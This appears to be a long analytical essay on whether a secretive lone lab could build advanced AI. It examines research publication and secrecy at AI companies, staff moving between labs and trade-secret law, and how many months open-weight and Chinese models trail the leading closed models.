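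A company can also profit from an idea that everyone knows. Bostrom points out that rivals take time to copy an idea, which gives the inventor a short head start. The inventor may also own something that the idea makes more valuable. In Bostrom's example, a mining company finds a way to reach ore it already owns, and profits even if competitors copy the technique. Similarly, an AI company that rents out computers can gain when more people use its free software. Doing original research also helps a company's staff understand what others discover.

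LeCun publishes mainly because researchers who keep their work private can fool themselves. He has seen ideas rise through the hierarchy of industrial laboratories and look amazing because nobody checked them. Managers find it hard to judge research that may take years to pay off, so a prize or 200 citations within a few months helps them. An outside check might also have corrected the wartime Germans' mistake about graphite.

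LeCun concludes that a team of ten people working in secret can't possibly build human-level AI. He adds that a problem someone can solve in secret probably wasn't very difficult. GCHQ's invention of public-key cryptography seems to be a counterexample. The rule is also circular, because he could answer any secret success by saying that the problem must have been easy. His point about unchecked mistakes is stronger, but it shows only that secrecy slows a team down. A team with a much better idea than everyone else might still finish first.

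### Who gains from openness

Critics use the field's openness as an argument against the lone-lab picture. If every developer has the same algorithms, the ones with the most computers and data will lead, and these are usually governments and rich companies. But Bostrom shows that openness can also help a small group, because it doesn't have to rediscover everything that a large one knows.

A made-up race shows how much difference this makes. Suppose a large lab makes discoveries nine times as fast as a small one, and an advanced AI needs three more discoveries, all equally hard. If both labs publish everything, each discovery has a 10 percent chance of coming from the small lab, so it has a 10 percent chance of making the last one. If neither publishes anything, the small lab has to make all three by itself before the large lab does. Its chance of winning is then

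0.1³ × (1 + 3 × 0.9 + 6 × 0.9²) ≈ 0.0086,

or a little under 1 percent. The three terms in the brackets cover the cases in which the large lab has made none, one or two of its discoveries when the small lab finishes. With more than three discoveries to make, the small lab's chance would be lower still.

The small lab's 10 percent chance matters only if the lab can also afford to run what it invents. Bostrom imagines a world where hardware is cheap and plentiful and only one final algorithm is missing, and Byrnes expects roughly the same. So a small team needs the large companies to keep publishing, and it loses more than those companies do when they stop.

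Bostrom worried more about what openness would do to safety. Suppose developers need six more months to make a system safe after it starts working. A developer with a one-year lead can take those six months, but one with a one-month lead would have to let a less careful rival go first. It would face a similar problem if the safe version ran a hundred times slower than the unsafe one. Openness tends to shorten leads, so it makes both problems worse.

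However, outsiders can find dangers that a developer has missed. Bostrom thinks developers deceive themselves more easily about safety than about capability, because they get more feedback on whether a system works. He therefore favoured openness about safety methods, as long as it didn't reveal too much else. For algorithms and code, he suggested a project could start open and close later, since anything it published early would probably have spread by the end. But a project that is free to close can't use its openness as a promise to share the benefits.

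### How OpenAI closed

When Bostrom wrote this, OpenAI was a new organisation with openness as part of its brand. It disclosed less about each of its next few major models:

| Model | Announced | Size published? | Weights released? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | June 2018 | Yes, 117 million parameters | Yes |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | Yes, 1.5 billion | Yes, after nine months |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | Yes, 175 billion | No |
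| GPT-4 | March 2023 | No | No |

OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2 because it feared people would use the model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released a small version first and larger ones in stages while it watched for misuse. But it had already published a paper on how the model worked. In August 2019 two researchers from Brown University used the paper to build their own full-size version with about $50,000 of cloud computing, and put it online. Because the method was public, withholding the full model had delayed others by about six months. OpenAI released the original in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

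With GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the method as well. Its technical report omitted the model's size, hardware, compute, data and training details, citing competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said at the time that competition was the more important reason, although he expected this to change. OpenAI did disclose that it had predicted GPT-4's final error from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. Rivals therefore learned that scaling laws still held for much larger models, which is useful to know before paying to train one. In 2025 OpenAI released open-weight models again, but not its best ones.

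### Publication limits at Google DeepMind

Google published the transformer, but in April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish research. The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) attributes the report to seven current and former DeepMind scientists. According to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), they described a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and said researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One of the scientists said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now."

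DeepMind also held back work for reasons other than protecting its methods. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* mentions results that made Google's models look weak, and others that revealed weaknesses in OpenAI's. Rivals couldn't have built much with these papers, but outsiders could have used them to judge each company's progress. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that DeepMind blocked some papers altogether, though DeepMind replied that it still shares much of its research.

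AI companies have little to gain from disclosing discoveries that others can use without paying, according to Nur Ahmed, an AI researcher at the University of Arkansas. In Xu's article, Ahmed contrasts them with drug companies, which can publish a discovery and still protect it with a patent.

Some people want more secrecy for the sake of safety. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) asks how developers could protect their "algorithmic secrets" and how governments could help. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose most important insights Yudkowsky had planned to keep private when it had an earlier name. They want governments to be able to halt dangerous AI work, and a halt would be harder to enforce if anyone could download the best algorithms.

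By 2026 the companies' secrecy was also affecting the outside evaluators who check their models for dangers. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what these evaluators could publish because they were worried about trade secrets. Bostrom had hoped that developers could be open about safety without revealing how their systems worked, but an evaluator may need to describe part of a system to explain what is wrong with it.

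### Scoring what companies disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores AI companies on how much they tell the public. It has 100 indicators, such as how much compute the final training run took, and a company earns a point for each one on which it discloses enough. Of the 100 indicators, 34 cover what goes into a model, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use and effects.

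The researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven sent in reports about themselves. For the other six, including Anthropic and DeepSeek, the researchers collected public information by hand and used an AI agent to look for anything they had missed. They also discussed the scores with the companies. The results fell into three groups:

| Companies | Average score |
|---|---|
| IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
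| Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

The overall average fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, which overstates the decline in transparency. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) changed its indicators and made several of them stricter. It also added four companies (DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney) that scored between 14 and 32. Without them, the average would have been about 49.

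Some companies did disclose less, however. AI21 Labs published the compute for its 2024 model, 6 × 10^23 operations, but not for the next one. Meta lost 29 points in a year, and OpenAI lost 14. Six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Amazon, earned no points for information about the model, such as its size and architecture.

Rivals can still learn from a company with a low score, because perhaps a quarter of the indicators cover information that would help them build a similar model. Others cover subjects such as water use, customers' data and protection for whistleblowers. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history. DeepSeek scored 32, although other frontier developers have learned a great deal from its papers.

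### Detailed papers from China

DeepSeek released the weights of its V3 model in December 2024, along with a long technical report. The report gives the model's size (671 billion parameters, with 37 billion used at a time) and the amount of training text. It also describes a form of attention that saves memory and a way to train with less precise numbers while keeping training stable. Moonshot, another Chinese company, used a very similar design for its Kimi K2 model the following year.

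DeepSeek also published a method of reinforcement learning that needs less computing power, adapted from one OpenAI published in 2017. In OpenAI's method, a second network estimates how well the model should do, and the training program compares each answer's score with that estimate. DeepSeek dropped the second network. Its model answers each question several times, and the program compares each answer's score with the group's average. Alibaba then used DeepSeek's method to train its own models, so the idea had passed from an American company to two Chinese competitors through published papers alone.

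Companies that are behind have less to hide and need attention more, which may be one reason Chinese developers publish so much. But DeepSeek and Alibaba both scored badly on the Transparency Index despite releasing their models' weights, and like other developers they say little about their data.

Publicly available models were still close behind the best closed ones in 2026. Mozilla found that the top four models on one widely used index in September were closed and the next four were open-weight. A major American laboratory had resumed releasing weights over the summer, and officials in Washington had considered banning open models but decided against it. If China's leading developers stopped publishing, or the United States reversed that decision, a small team would have much less to work with.

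### What the counts can't show

John Ioannidis, who studies scientific research at Stanford, and his colleagues counted papers whose first or corresponding author worked at any of the 317 private AI companies that had ever been worth more than $1 billion. 许 reports that they found 2,077 papers, and that more than half the companies had none. OpenAI accounted for nearly 40 percent of the citations, although only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had published five or more of the papers. Together, the companies produced one in every 1,000 AI papers in 2025, according to the blog Roughly Daily.

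These figures make the industry look more secretive than it is. The sample excludes Google and Meta because their shares trade publicly, and many of the companies it includes mostly apply other people's models. Ioannidis and his colleagues also left out blog posts and technical reports, where AI companies now announce much of their work. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, thinks where a company publishes matters less than whether it releases enough code, data or weights for others to check its claims and build on them.

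By contrast, MIT Sloan reports that the number of papers with industry co-authors has nearly doubled since 2000. But a company can publish hundreds of papers and withhold the one a rival most wants. Citations are similarly limited, because unpublished ideas have none, and a citation can show that one company's researchers read another's paper but not whether the idea went into a product.

Published ideas can come into use quickly. LeCun recalls that nearly every speech recognition system on mobile phones used a neural network within eighteen months of the first papers showing that this worked better. Companies adopted neural networks for image recognition within months. He also remembers the transformer paper gathering around 700 citations before it was presented at a conference. A lone lab that publishes an important idea should therefore expect to lose most of its advantage within a year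 or two.

### Whether the next advance will spread

Publication explains well how today's leading AI companies arose. OpenAI built on Google's design, Meta on DeepMind's correction, and DeepSeek on all of them. Critics of the lone-lab picture are right that none of these companies could have got as far in isolation.

It is a weaker guide to the next big advance, because the company that makes it will probably try to keep it secret. The secret may not last long. OpenAI showed in September 2024 that a model could solve much harder problems if it learned to reason at length, but didn't publish the method. Four months later, DeepSeek published its own method with its R1 model. As with the atomic bomb, other people found the problem easier once they knew that it had a solution. A company that used its advance only internally wouldn't reveal even that a solution existed.

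Chinese developers still publish their research, but this doesn't fully make up for secrecy elsewhere. OpenAI can read DeepSeek's papers as easily as a start-up can, and it also has its own unpublished work. Open research can bring a small team fairly close to the frontier, but the team would have to find the leaders' unpublished methods, or better ones, by itself.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thinks this secrecy is slowing the whole field. He said in January 2026 that commercial pressure now keeps companies from sharing some of their work, which he called a shame but understandable. *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that people at the top AI companies, asked the same question earlier, tended to say that secrecy makes no difference because researchers change employers so often that the companies might as well publish.

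## How staff moving between companies carries knowledge with them

People at the top AI companies who think job moves make secrecy pointless are partly right. Researchers take valuable knowledge with them, but most of it goes to a few other rich companies.

### What a researcher may take

An American researcher who moves to a rival may not take documents, code or trained models, or use her old employer's trade secrets, even from memory. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a trade secret is information that is valuable because other people don't know it, and that its owner has made reasonable efforts to protect. The exact mix of data in a training run could be one. The new employer also breaks the law if it uses such a secret and knows, or ought to know, where it came from.

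A researcher who changes companies may legally take her general skill and experience with her, including how to plan a large training run, how to tell a bug from a bad idea, and which kinds of approach tend to work. The law is less clear about knowledge of what failed. The official comments to the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, say that proof that a process doesn't work can be a trade secret if it took long and expensive research to get. But it is very hard to catch someone using this knowledge, because she uses it by not suggesting experiments she knows will fail.

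Suppose a company tests 40 changes to its training method at $500,000 each, and four of them help. A rival testing the same list would spend $20 million. If an employee who left the company for the rival revealed which four had worked, she would probably be giving away a trade secret, and the rival could check them for $2 million. If she only had a feeling that half the list was hopeless, she would still save the rival $10 million, and the company would struggle to identify what she had taken.

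People also know things they can't write down. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories trying to copy a new kind of gas laser. The design had been published, but he found that nobody had got the laser working from written sources alone. Every team that succeeded had been in contact with someone who had already built one, and some teams with such contact still failed. In one case the cause was an electrical lead that was too long.

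Large training runs can fail for mundane reasons. When Meta trained a 175-billion-parameter model between November 2021 and January 2022, hardware failures forced its engineers to restart the run by hand at least 35 times. Meta published the engineers' logbook, but most companies don't, so an outsider who wants to learn how their engineers handled such failures has to hire one of them.

### Silicon Valley and Route 128

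California law makes it easy for companies to hire their competitors' staff. Many employers elsewhere use non-compete clauses, which stop people from working for a competitor for a year or two after they leave. California has refused to enforce nearly all of them since 1872, and most of the leading American AI companies are based there.

In *Regional Advantage* (1994), AnnaLee Saxenian compared Silicon Valley with Route 128, the motorway around Boston where many East Coast electronics companies had settled. Both were leading centres of the industry in the mid-1970s, but between 1975 and 1990 Silicon Valley added about 150,000 technology jobs, three times as many as Route 128. Saxenian thought the main difference was in how companies dealt with one another. Boston's large companies made most things themselves, guarded their work and expected people to stay. Engineers in California changed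 jobs often, kept in touch with former colleagues and swapped technical advice, even when they worked for competitors.

The law professor Ronald Gilson (1999) accepted most of this but thought the culture had grown out of the law. Massachusetts courts enforced reasonable non-compete clauses, so an engineer there might have to wait to join a competitor until her knowledge was out of date. Gilson argued that California's companies would never have chosen their own system, because each would have liked to hire freely while stopping its own staff from leaving. The old statute gave them no choice. Trade-secret law still applied, but suing was expensive and a company could rarely prove much.

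In his 2011 debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson said companies locating in Silicon Valley accept that their ideas will leak out because other companies' ideas will leak in. An isolated lab gives up this exchange. It can still read what others publish, but it doesn't hear about their failed experiments.

Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer (2006) later tested parts of the argument and found that college-educated men in Silicon Valley's computer industry changed employers about 40 percent more often than the industry average. Computer workers elsewhere in California also changed jobs often, as Gilson would expect, but workers in the state's other industries didn't, so the law can't be the whole explanation.

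A legal change in Michigan came closer to an experiment. In 1985 the state's legislators repealed a ban on non-compete clauses, apparently by accident, while reforming competition law. Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2009) used patents to track inventors as they changed employers. Compared with inventors in states that didn't enforce the clauses, those in Michigan became about 8 percent less likely to move. The fall was larger among narrow specialists, a group that includes most AI researchers.

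These studies show that the law affects how often people move between companies, but not that this movement made Silicon Valley rich, since the region also had Stanford, defence contracts and a great deal of venture capital. This limitation matters less for the lone-lab picture, which depends on whether secrets leak rather than whether the leaks create wealth.

### From Google to OpenAI to Anthropic

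The leading AI companies have hired from one another from the start. In *Pathways to AGI*, Fletcher and Khan (2026) mapped the careers of about 60 prominent people and their links with about 40 organisations. They found OpenAI at the centre, with more arrivals and departures than any other organisation. Many of its people came from Google Brain, then one of Google's two main AI laboratories. One of them was Ilya Sutskever, who has since left OpenAI to co-found Safe Superintelligence.

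All eight people who wrote the transformer paper have since left Google. Łukasz Kaiser joined OpenAI, and the other seven co-founded companies, including Cohere, Character.AI, Essential AI and Sakana AI. Noam Shazeer left in 2021 after Google refused to release a chatbot he had helped to build. According to 钛媒体's *三天内连失两位传奇* (2026), Google got him back three years later for about $2.7 billion and made him joint head of its Gemini models. He moved to OpenAI in June 2026, less than two years after his return.

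The founding of Anthropic is the best example of staff carrying knowledge between companies. Between December 2020 and early 2021, a group of senior researchers left OpenAI, mainly because they disagreed with its approach to safety. They included Dario Amodei, its head of research, Tom Brown, lead author on the GPT-3 paper, and Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who had worked on scaling laws. Few people had more experience training large language models. Fletcher and Khan point out that both companies then used the same scaling research to plan their models. OpenAI had already published that research, but Anthropic also had the people who knew how GPT-3's training had gone.

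The French company Mistral started in 2023 with one founder from DeepMind and two from Meta who had worked on LLaMA. It released a good small language model within about five months. A team that had to learn everything from papers could not have done this so quickly, although the papers and Meta's published work helped.

Hiring experienced people doesn't always transfer what they know. Elon Musk's xAI recruited Igor Babuschkin, who had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, as a co-founder. Fletcher and Khan think xAI never made systematic use of his experience in reinforcement learning. They may have missed something, since xAI publishes very little about how it trains its models.

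People also return to companies they have left. In late 2024 Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, began to assemble a new company, Thinking Machines Lab. She hired many of the people who had turned GPT-4o from a raw model into a finished assistant. The company raised about $2 billion in July 2025, but in January 2026 Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz returned to OpenAI together, and Fortune (2026) reported that at least two more researchers were leaving. Those who returned had been away for about 15 months and now knew how a competitor worked.

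Meta ran the most expensive recruiting campaign in 2025, while setting up a new superintelligence laboratory. Mark Zuckerberg personally made offers to people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Apple, according to OODA Loop. Sam Altman said some OpenAI staff had turned down signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's chief technology officer replied that Meta made such offers for only a few very senior posts. Amodei said he wouldn't match Meta's offers because that would be unfair to equally talented people Meta hadn't approached. At least two of Meta's recruits returned to OpenAI within weeks.

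Many of the best-known departures in 2026 were from Google. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) lists John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-folding program AlphaFold and went to Anthropic, and David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and started a company now worth $5.1 billion. In August Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left after 27 years to start a company with three colleagues.

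Fletcher and Khan conclude that the network is small, dense and "deeply insular". But they chose people who held leading roles in leading organisations and could be expected to know one another, and they counted investments and research collaborations as links, as well as jobs. A study of a thousand ordinary engineers might produce quite different results.

### How many people leave

Two companies have collected broader figures. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, used LinkedIn profiles to work out how many people were still at each company two years after joining. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* says the figure for Anthropic covers people it hired between 2021 and early 2023.

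| Company | Still there after two years | Equivalent loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% |
| Meta (the whole company) | 64% | 20% |

The last column assumes that people leave at a steady rate. SignalFire left out newer companies such as xAI and DeepSeek, and self-written profiles can be wrong or out of date. The figures also cover all kinds of staff, while the people who know the most important secrets may be more loyal or get better offers.

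With those warnings, the figures give a rough idea of how long a secret could stay inside one company. If a share R of staff remain after two years and people decide independently, the chance that none of n people leaves within a year is

R^(n/2).

For ten people at Anthropic's rate, this is 0.8^5, or about 33 percent. So there is a 67 percent chance that at least one of them leaves:

| People who know the secret | Chance that one leaves within a year, at Anthropic's rate | At OpenAI's rate |
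|---|---|---|
| 3 | 28% | 45% |
| 10 | 67% | 86% |
| 50 | Over 99% | Over 99% |

This is a crude model. People often leave in groups, as Anthropic's founders did, which makes long periods without departures more likely than the table suggests. Many go to universities, retire or start companies that do something else, and some who join a rival share nothing they know. Still, a frontier model needs the work of far more than 50 people, so any company that builds one should expect someone who knows a lot about it to leave each year. A team of three has a much better chance of keeping its secret, as GCHQ did, but is too small to build a frontier model.

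SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to leave Anthropic for OpenAI, and nearly 11 times as likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic as to go the other way. It acknowledges that DeepMind's larger and longer-serving staff explain part of the imbalance. If DeepMind had five times as many engineers as Anthropic, and engineers at both were equally likely to switch to the other company, five would leave DeepMind for Anthropic for every one who moved in the opposite direction.

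A newer analysis by Zeki Data, a British company, covers 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies. It uses public information from August 2026 and excludes managers and executives. Nolan reports that DeepMind's ratio of hires to departures fell from 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about two in the third quarter of 2026. In 2025, the ratio was 22 at Anthropic, 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta.

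These ratios reflect growth more than loyalty. If two companies each lose 100 people, but one hires 2,200 and the other 200, their ratios will be 22 and 2. Anthropic's research and engineering staff has grown by 152 percent a year since 2022, and DeepMind's by 27 percent.

The same caution applies to Zeki's finding that DeepMind had a net loss of specialists in language models and multimodal systems, which also handle images and sound. These specialists made up 19.2 percent of the people who left in the past year and 15.6 percent of those who joined, but these shares alone don't show whether their number fell. If DeepMind hired two people for each one it lost, about 31 of these specialists joined for every 19 who left.

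According to Zeki, 25 percent of the people who left DeepMind in the past twelve months went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI. These three direct competitors therefore hired 60 percent of those who left.

### What slows them down

DeepMind has its headquarters in London, where the law is more favorable to employers. English courts will enforce a non-compete clause if it is no broader than the employer reasonably needs to protect its business. In April 2025 Business Insider reported that DeepMind used such clauses to bar some of its British staff from working for a competitor for up to a year, while on full pay. Nando de Freitas, who had left DeepMind and was then at Microsoft, wrote that every week someone at DeepMind asked him in despair how to get out of their non-compete. In 2023 the British government promised to limit the clauses to three months, but it lost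 office in 2024 before doing so.

Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. If so, somebody who waits a year between jobs comes back knowing methods that need about six times as much compute as the new ones. After six months, the factor would be about 2.4. Her broader judgement should stay useful for longer, and she can keep reading papers, although she'll miss whatever the companies no longer publish.

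Companies also limit how much any one person knows. According to a Financial Times report in July 2025, OpenAI staff working on o1, its first model to reason at length, had to check that a colleague was inside the project's "tent" before discussing it in the office. General Groves divided up knowledge in a similar way at the Manhattan Project. This can keep a specific technique secret, but it also excludes colleagues who might have noticed a mistake, and AI researchers have to know a good deal about a model to improve it.

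In California, pay is probably the strongest deterrent to researchers changing companies. AI companies give their researchers shares that they earn over several years, so those who leave early give up the shares they haven't yet earned. Fortune (2025) describes rivals trying to keep their best researchers with "sky-high pay" as well as non-compete clauses. But a rival with enough money can make up for the lost shares, as Meta was willing to do. Several current and former DeepMind employees told Nolan that one reason people left was the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before these companies went public.

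More secrecy may even drive people away. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, says that DeepMind lost staff at the same time as it tightened its rules on publishing, and Zeki's researchers think the rules may have made it less attractive to people who care about research. The timing isn't strong evidence, since OpenAI and Anthropic were also rising in those years and Google was pushing internally to build products. But if Zeki is right, a company that stops publishing to protect an idea is more likely to lose the people who had it.

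### When a company sues

xAI's suit against OpenAI is the fullest test so far of trade-secret law in this field. In September 2025 xAI claimed that former employees had taken confidential information, including source code for its Grok chatbot, when they left for OpenAI. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026 but allowed xAI to try again. She wrote that xAI had pointed to no misconduct by OpenAI, only to "eight former xAI employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026).

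xAI asked for six months to investigate. Lin refused, because she thought it should have done that before suing. In its new complaint, xAI added that OpenAI had encouraged a new employee to talk about his previous work. Lin dismissed the case for good in June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) summarises her view that asking a new hire about past work is not the same as encouraging theft. At most, she found, xAI had described OpenAI passively receiving information, which the Defend Trade Secrets Act doesn't forbid.

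In July 2026 xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and the appeal was apparently still pending in early December. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI* reports that OpenAI wants xAI to pay more than $1 million in legal expenses. To get the money, OpenAI has to persuade Lin that xAI sued in bad faith, which is much harder than showing that xAI was wrong.

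Lin's decision follows earlier Californian cases. A commentary on Mondaq explains that a company doesn't break the law by possessing a secret it never uses, and that courts won't assume it used one just because somebody took a similar job there. If the case had gone on, xAI would also have had trouble proving that OpenAI had used what the employees took, a problem raised in Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*. A trained model's parameters don't show who first thought of a particular training method.

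The law has more force when a departing employee takes files. In 2016 Anthony Levandowski left Google's self-driving car project after downloading about 14,000 of its documents, and Uber soon acquired his new company. Uber settled the resulting lawsuit in 2018 for shares worth about $245 million, and Levandowski later pleaded guilty to stealing a trade secret. Google had logs of the downloads, evidence it would not have had if he had relied only on memory.

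Apple's current suit against OpenAI, which is about devices, also depends on physical and electronic evidence. Apple sued in July 2026, claiming that OpenAI had asked Apple staff to bring designs and prototypes to job interviews, and that more than 400 former Apple employees now worked at OpenAI. OpenAI says it has no interest in other companies' trade secrets. In October it agreed not to use the disputed information and to copy the contents of 14 employees' devices for examination, according to Levytam (2026), in *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets [Report]*. OpenAI has also accused one of its own former employees of taking files to Apple, as Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple* describes. The judge has since ordered OpenAI to reveal more about how it recruits, according to AppleInsider's *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests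 for OpenAI information* (2026), so a suit can burden a company long before it is decided.

Gilson's account of Silicon Valley still seems about right for AI. A company can sometimes stop its documents from reaching a rival, but it has very little chance of stopping its former researchers from using their skills there.

### A small circle

Because staff move between companies, one large American company is unlikely to keep a widely known method from the others for years. These moves help everyone else much less. A university group can read DeepSeek's papers for free, but it can't outbid Meta for someone who has trained a frontier model. The researchers Hurd describes as leaving to start their own companies and "bringing some of their friends with them" can raise a billion dollars before they have a product.

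Hiring also can't explain how Chinese companies caught up. Fortune says that DeepSeek and Moonshot built competitive models although they don't recruit from the same pool as the American companies. There are exceptions, such as Wu Yonghui, who left Google for ByteDance in 2025. But more of China's researchers are staying at home. The share of top AI researchers who work in China rose from 27 percent in 2022 to 41 percent in 2025, while the American share fell from 46 to 34 percent, according to The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*. China's developers learned from America mainly through papers and models, so they would lose more than OpenAI or Anthropic would if American companies published nothing.

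Yann LeCun thinks the constant exchange of staff has made the companies too alike. At the VivaTech conference in Paris in 2026, he said that every laboratory poaches the same engineers and competes on the same benchmarks, so none of them can risk trying anything different. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports that he called the result a monoculture, built on "a bit of a delusion" that bigger language models will lead to human-level intelligence. LeCun has an interest in saying this, because he left Meta to start AMI Labs, which is pursuing another approach. Companies might also have settled on language models because the models keep improving. But Fletcher and Khan similarly worry that people who learned the field in the same few places share the same assumptions and the same gaps in their knowledge.

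If LeCun is right, frequent job moves could help a lone lab in one way. Researchers who all come from the same few companies will quickly spread any improvement to language models, but they may all overlook the kind of algorithm that Byrnes expects. A small group that found it might have no former colleagues at OpenAI who could learn of it. Once the group began to hire, its knowledge would start to leak as it does from other companies.

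A secret team could instead start with people from the leading companies. They would already know how to train a frontier model, and in California their employers couldn't stop them from leaving. But their knowledge would immediately start to go out of date, and the team could update it only by hiring more people, who would expect to be able to leave again. Outsiders would probably also notice the hiring. Georgii Flerov inferred that the American bomb project existed because physicists had stopped publishing on fission, and today the data companies Zeki and SignalFire can follow thousands of researchers through public profiles. Newspapers would report it within days if a dozen well-known researchers left their jobs without saying where they were going.

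## How quickly rivals catch up with a leader

The leading American companies usually match one another within weeks or a few months. Chinese developers, who make most of the best open-weight models, tend to be three to nine months behind them. A researcher who changes companies can explain an idea to her new colleagues in an afternoon, but they still need time to turn it into a model.

### How to measure a lead

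Outsiders can't watch a company's progress directly, so they compare when different companies' models first reach the same test score. If one company's model reaches 70 in January and a rival's reaches it in June, the rival is five months behind on that test. Developers sometimes train their models for a particular test, so the better measures combine many tests.

Open-weight models were on average four months behind the world's best model between 1 January and 28 May 2026, according to Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. For each day in that period, Epoch AI measured the lag by finding the last date on which the world's best model scored no higher than that day's best open-weight model.

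That figure depends on a generous rule. Because test scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from random samples of the scores. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. If the open-weight model must score higher outright, the average lag is six months. Epoch AI also found an average gap of eight points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which were released eight and a half months apart. A follower improving at OpenAI's pace might therefore need more than six months to reach today's frontier.

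These comparisons use released models, and the leading companies often have better ones that they haven't released. Epoch AI warns that it may be underestimating the gap for this reason. The size of the error depends on how long each company waits:

real lead = measured lead + leader's delay − follower's delay.

Suppose the leader keeps each model for five months before releasing it, and the follower keeps each of its models for one month. A four-month lead measured by release dates would then be a real lead of eight months.

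### The gaps in 2026

Epoch AI's data show that the three leading American companies released about equally capable models within eight weeks in early 2026. Google's model of 19 February scored 156.6, OpenAI's of 5 March scored 156.1, and Anthropic's of 16 April scored 156.2. Each score is uncertain by several points, so these differences are too small to rank the models.

The leading labs were still overtaking one another at the end of the year. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* ranks models by its Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests, including tests of coding and scientific work. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on 28 October. Three weeks later, Google's next model, Gemini 4 Neon, entered in third place, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

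Open-weight models are further behind, but how far depends on the test. In June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, compared it with American models on a broad set of tasks. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested how well GLM-5.2 could break into computer systems. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) used Artificial Analysis's scores to find the earliest closed model that had scored as well.

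| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model with a similar result | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis's index, as used by yaroslavvb | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| UK AISI's short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI's overall measure | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| UK AISI's long simulated attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

The same model was therefore three to seven months behind, depending on the test. The longest lag comes from an attack on a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. UK AISI has only a few tests of this kind and gives them less weight. But if open-weight models really do worse on long tasks, the shorter lags make them look closer to the frontier than they are. Epoch AI also finds that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise scores on the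 public ones.

More recent results are near the upper end of this range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a September test of reasoning about photos of half-built IKEA furniture, and six to seven months on hacking skills in October.

The lag can also grow suddenly when the leaders make a big advance. UK AISI found that open-weight models' lag in hacking had shrunk from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months, but warned that open-weight models might not match the large jumps that two closed models had made in April 2026. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared with the newest American models. In one test, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. In a separate test, the American models achieved the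 most serious kind of break-in on about 20 of 41 software flaws, while Kimi K3 achieved it on none.

The gap between the United States and China is similar, because the best open-weight models are mostly Chinese. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to late 2025, though the gap ranged from 4 to 14 months. In spring 2026, CAISI put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the US frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

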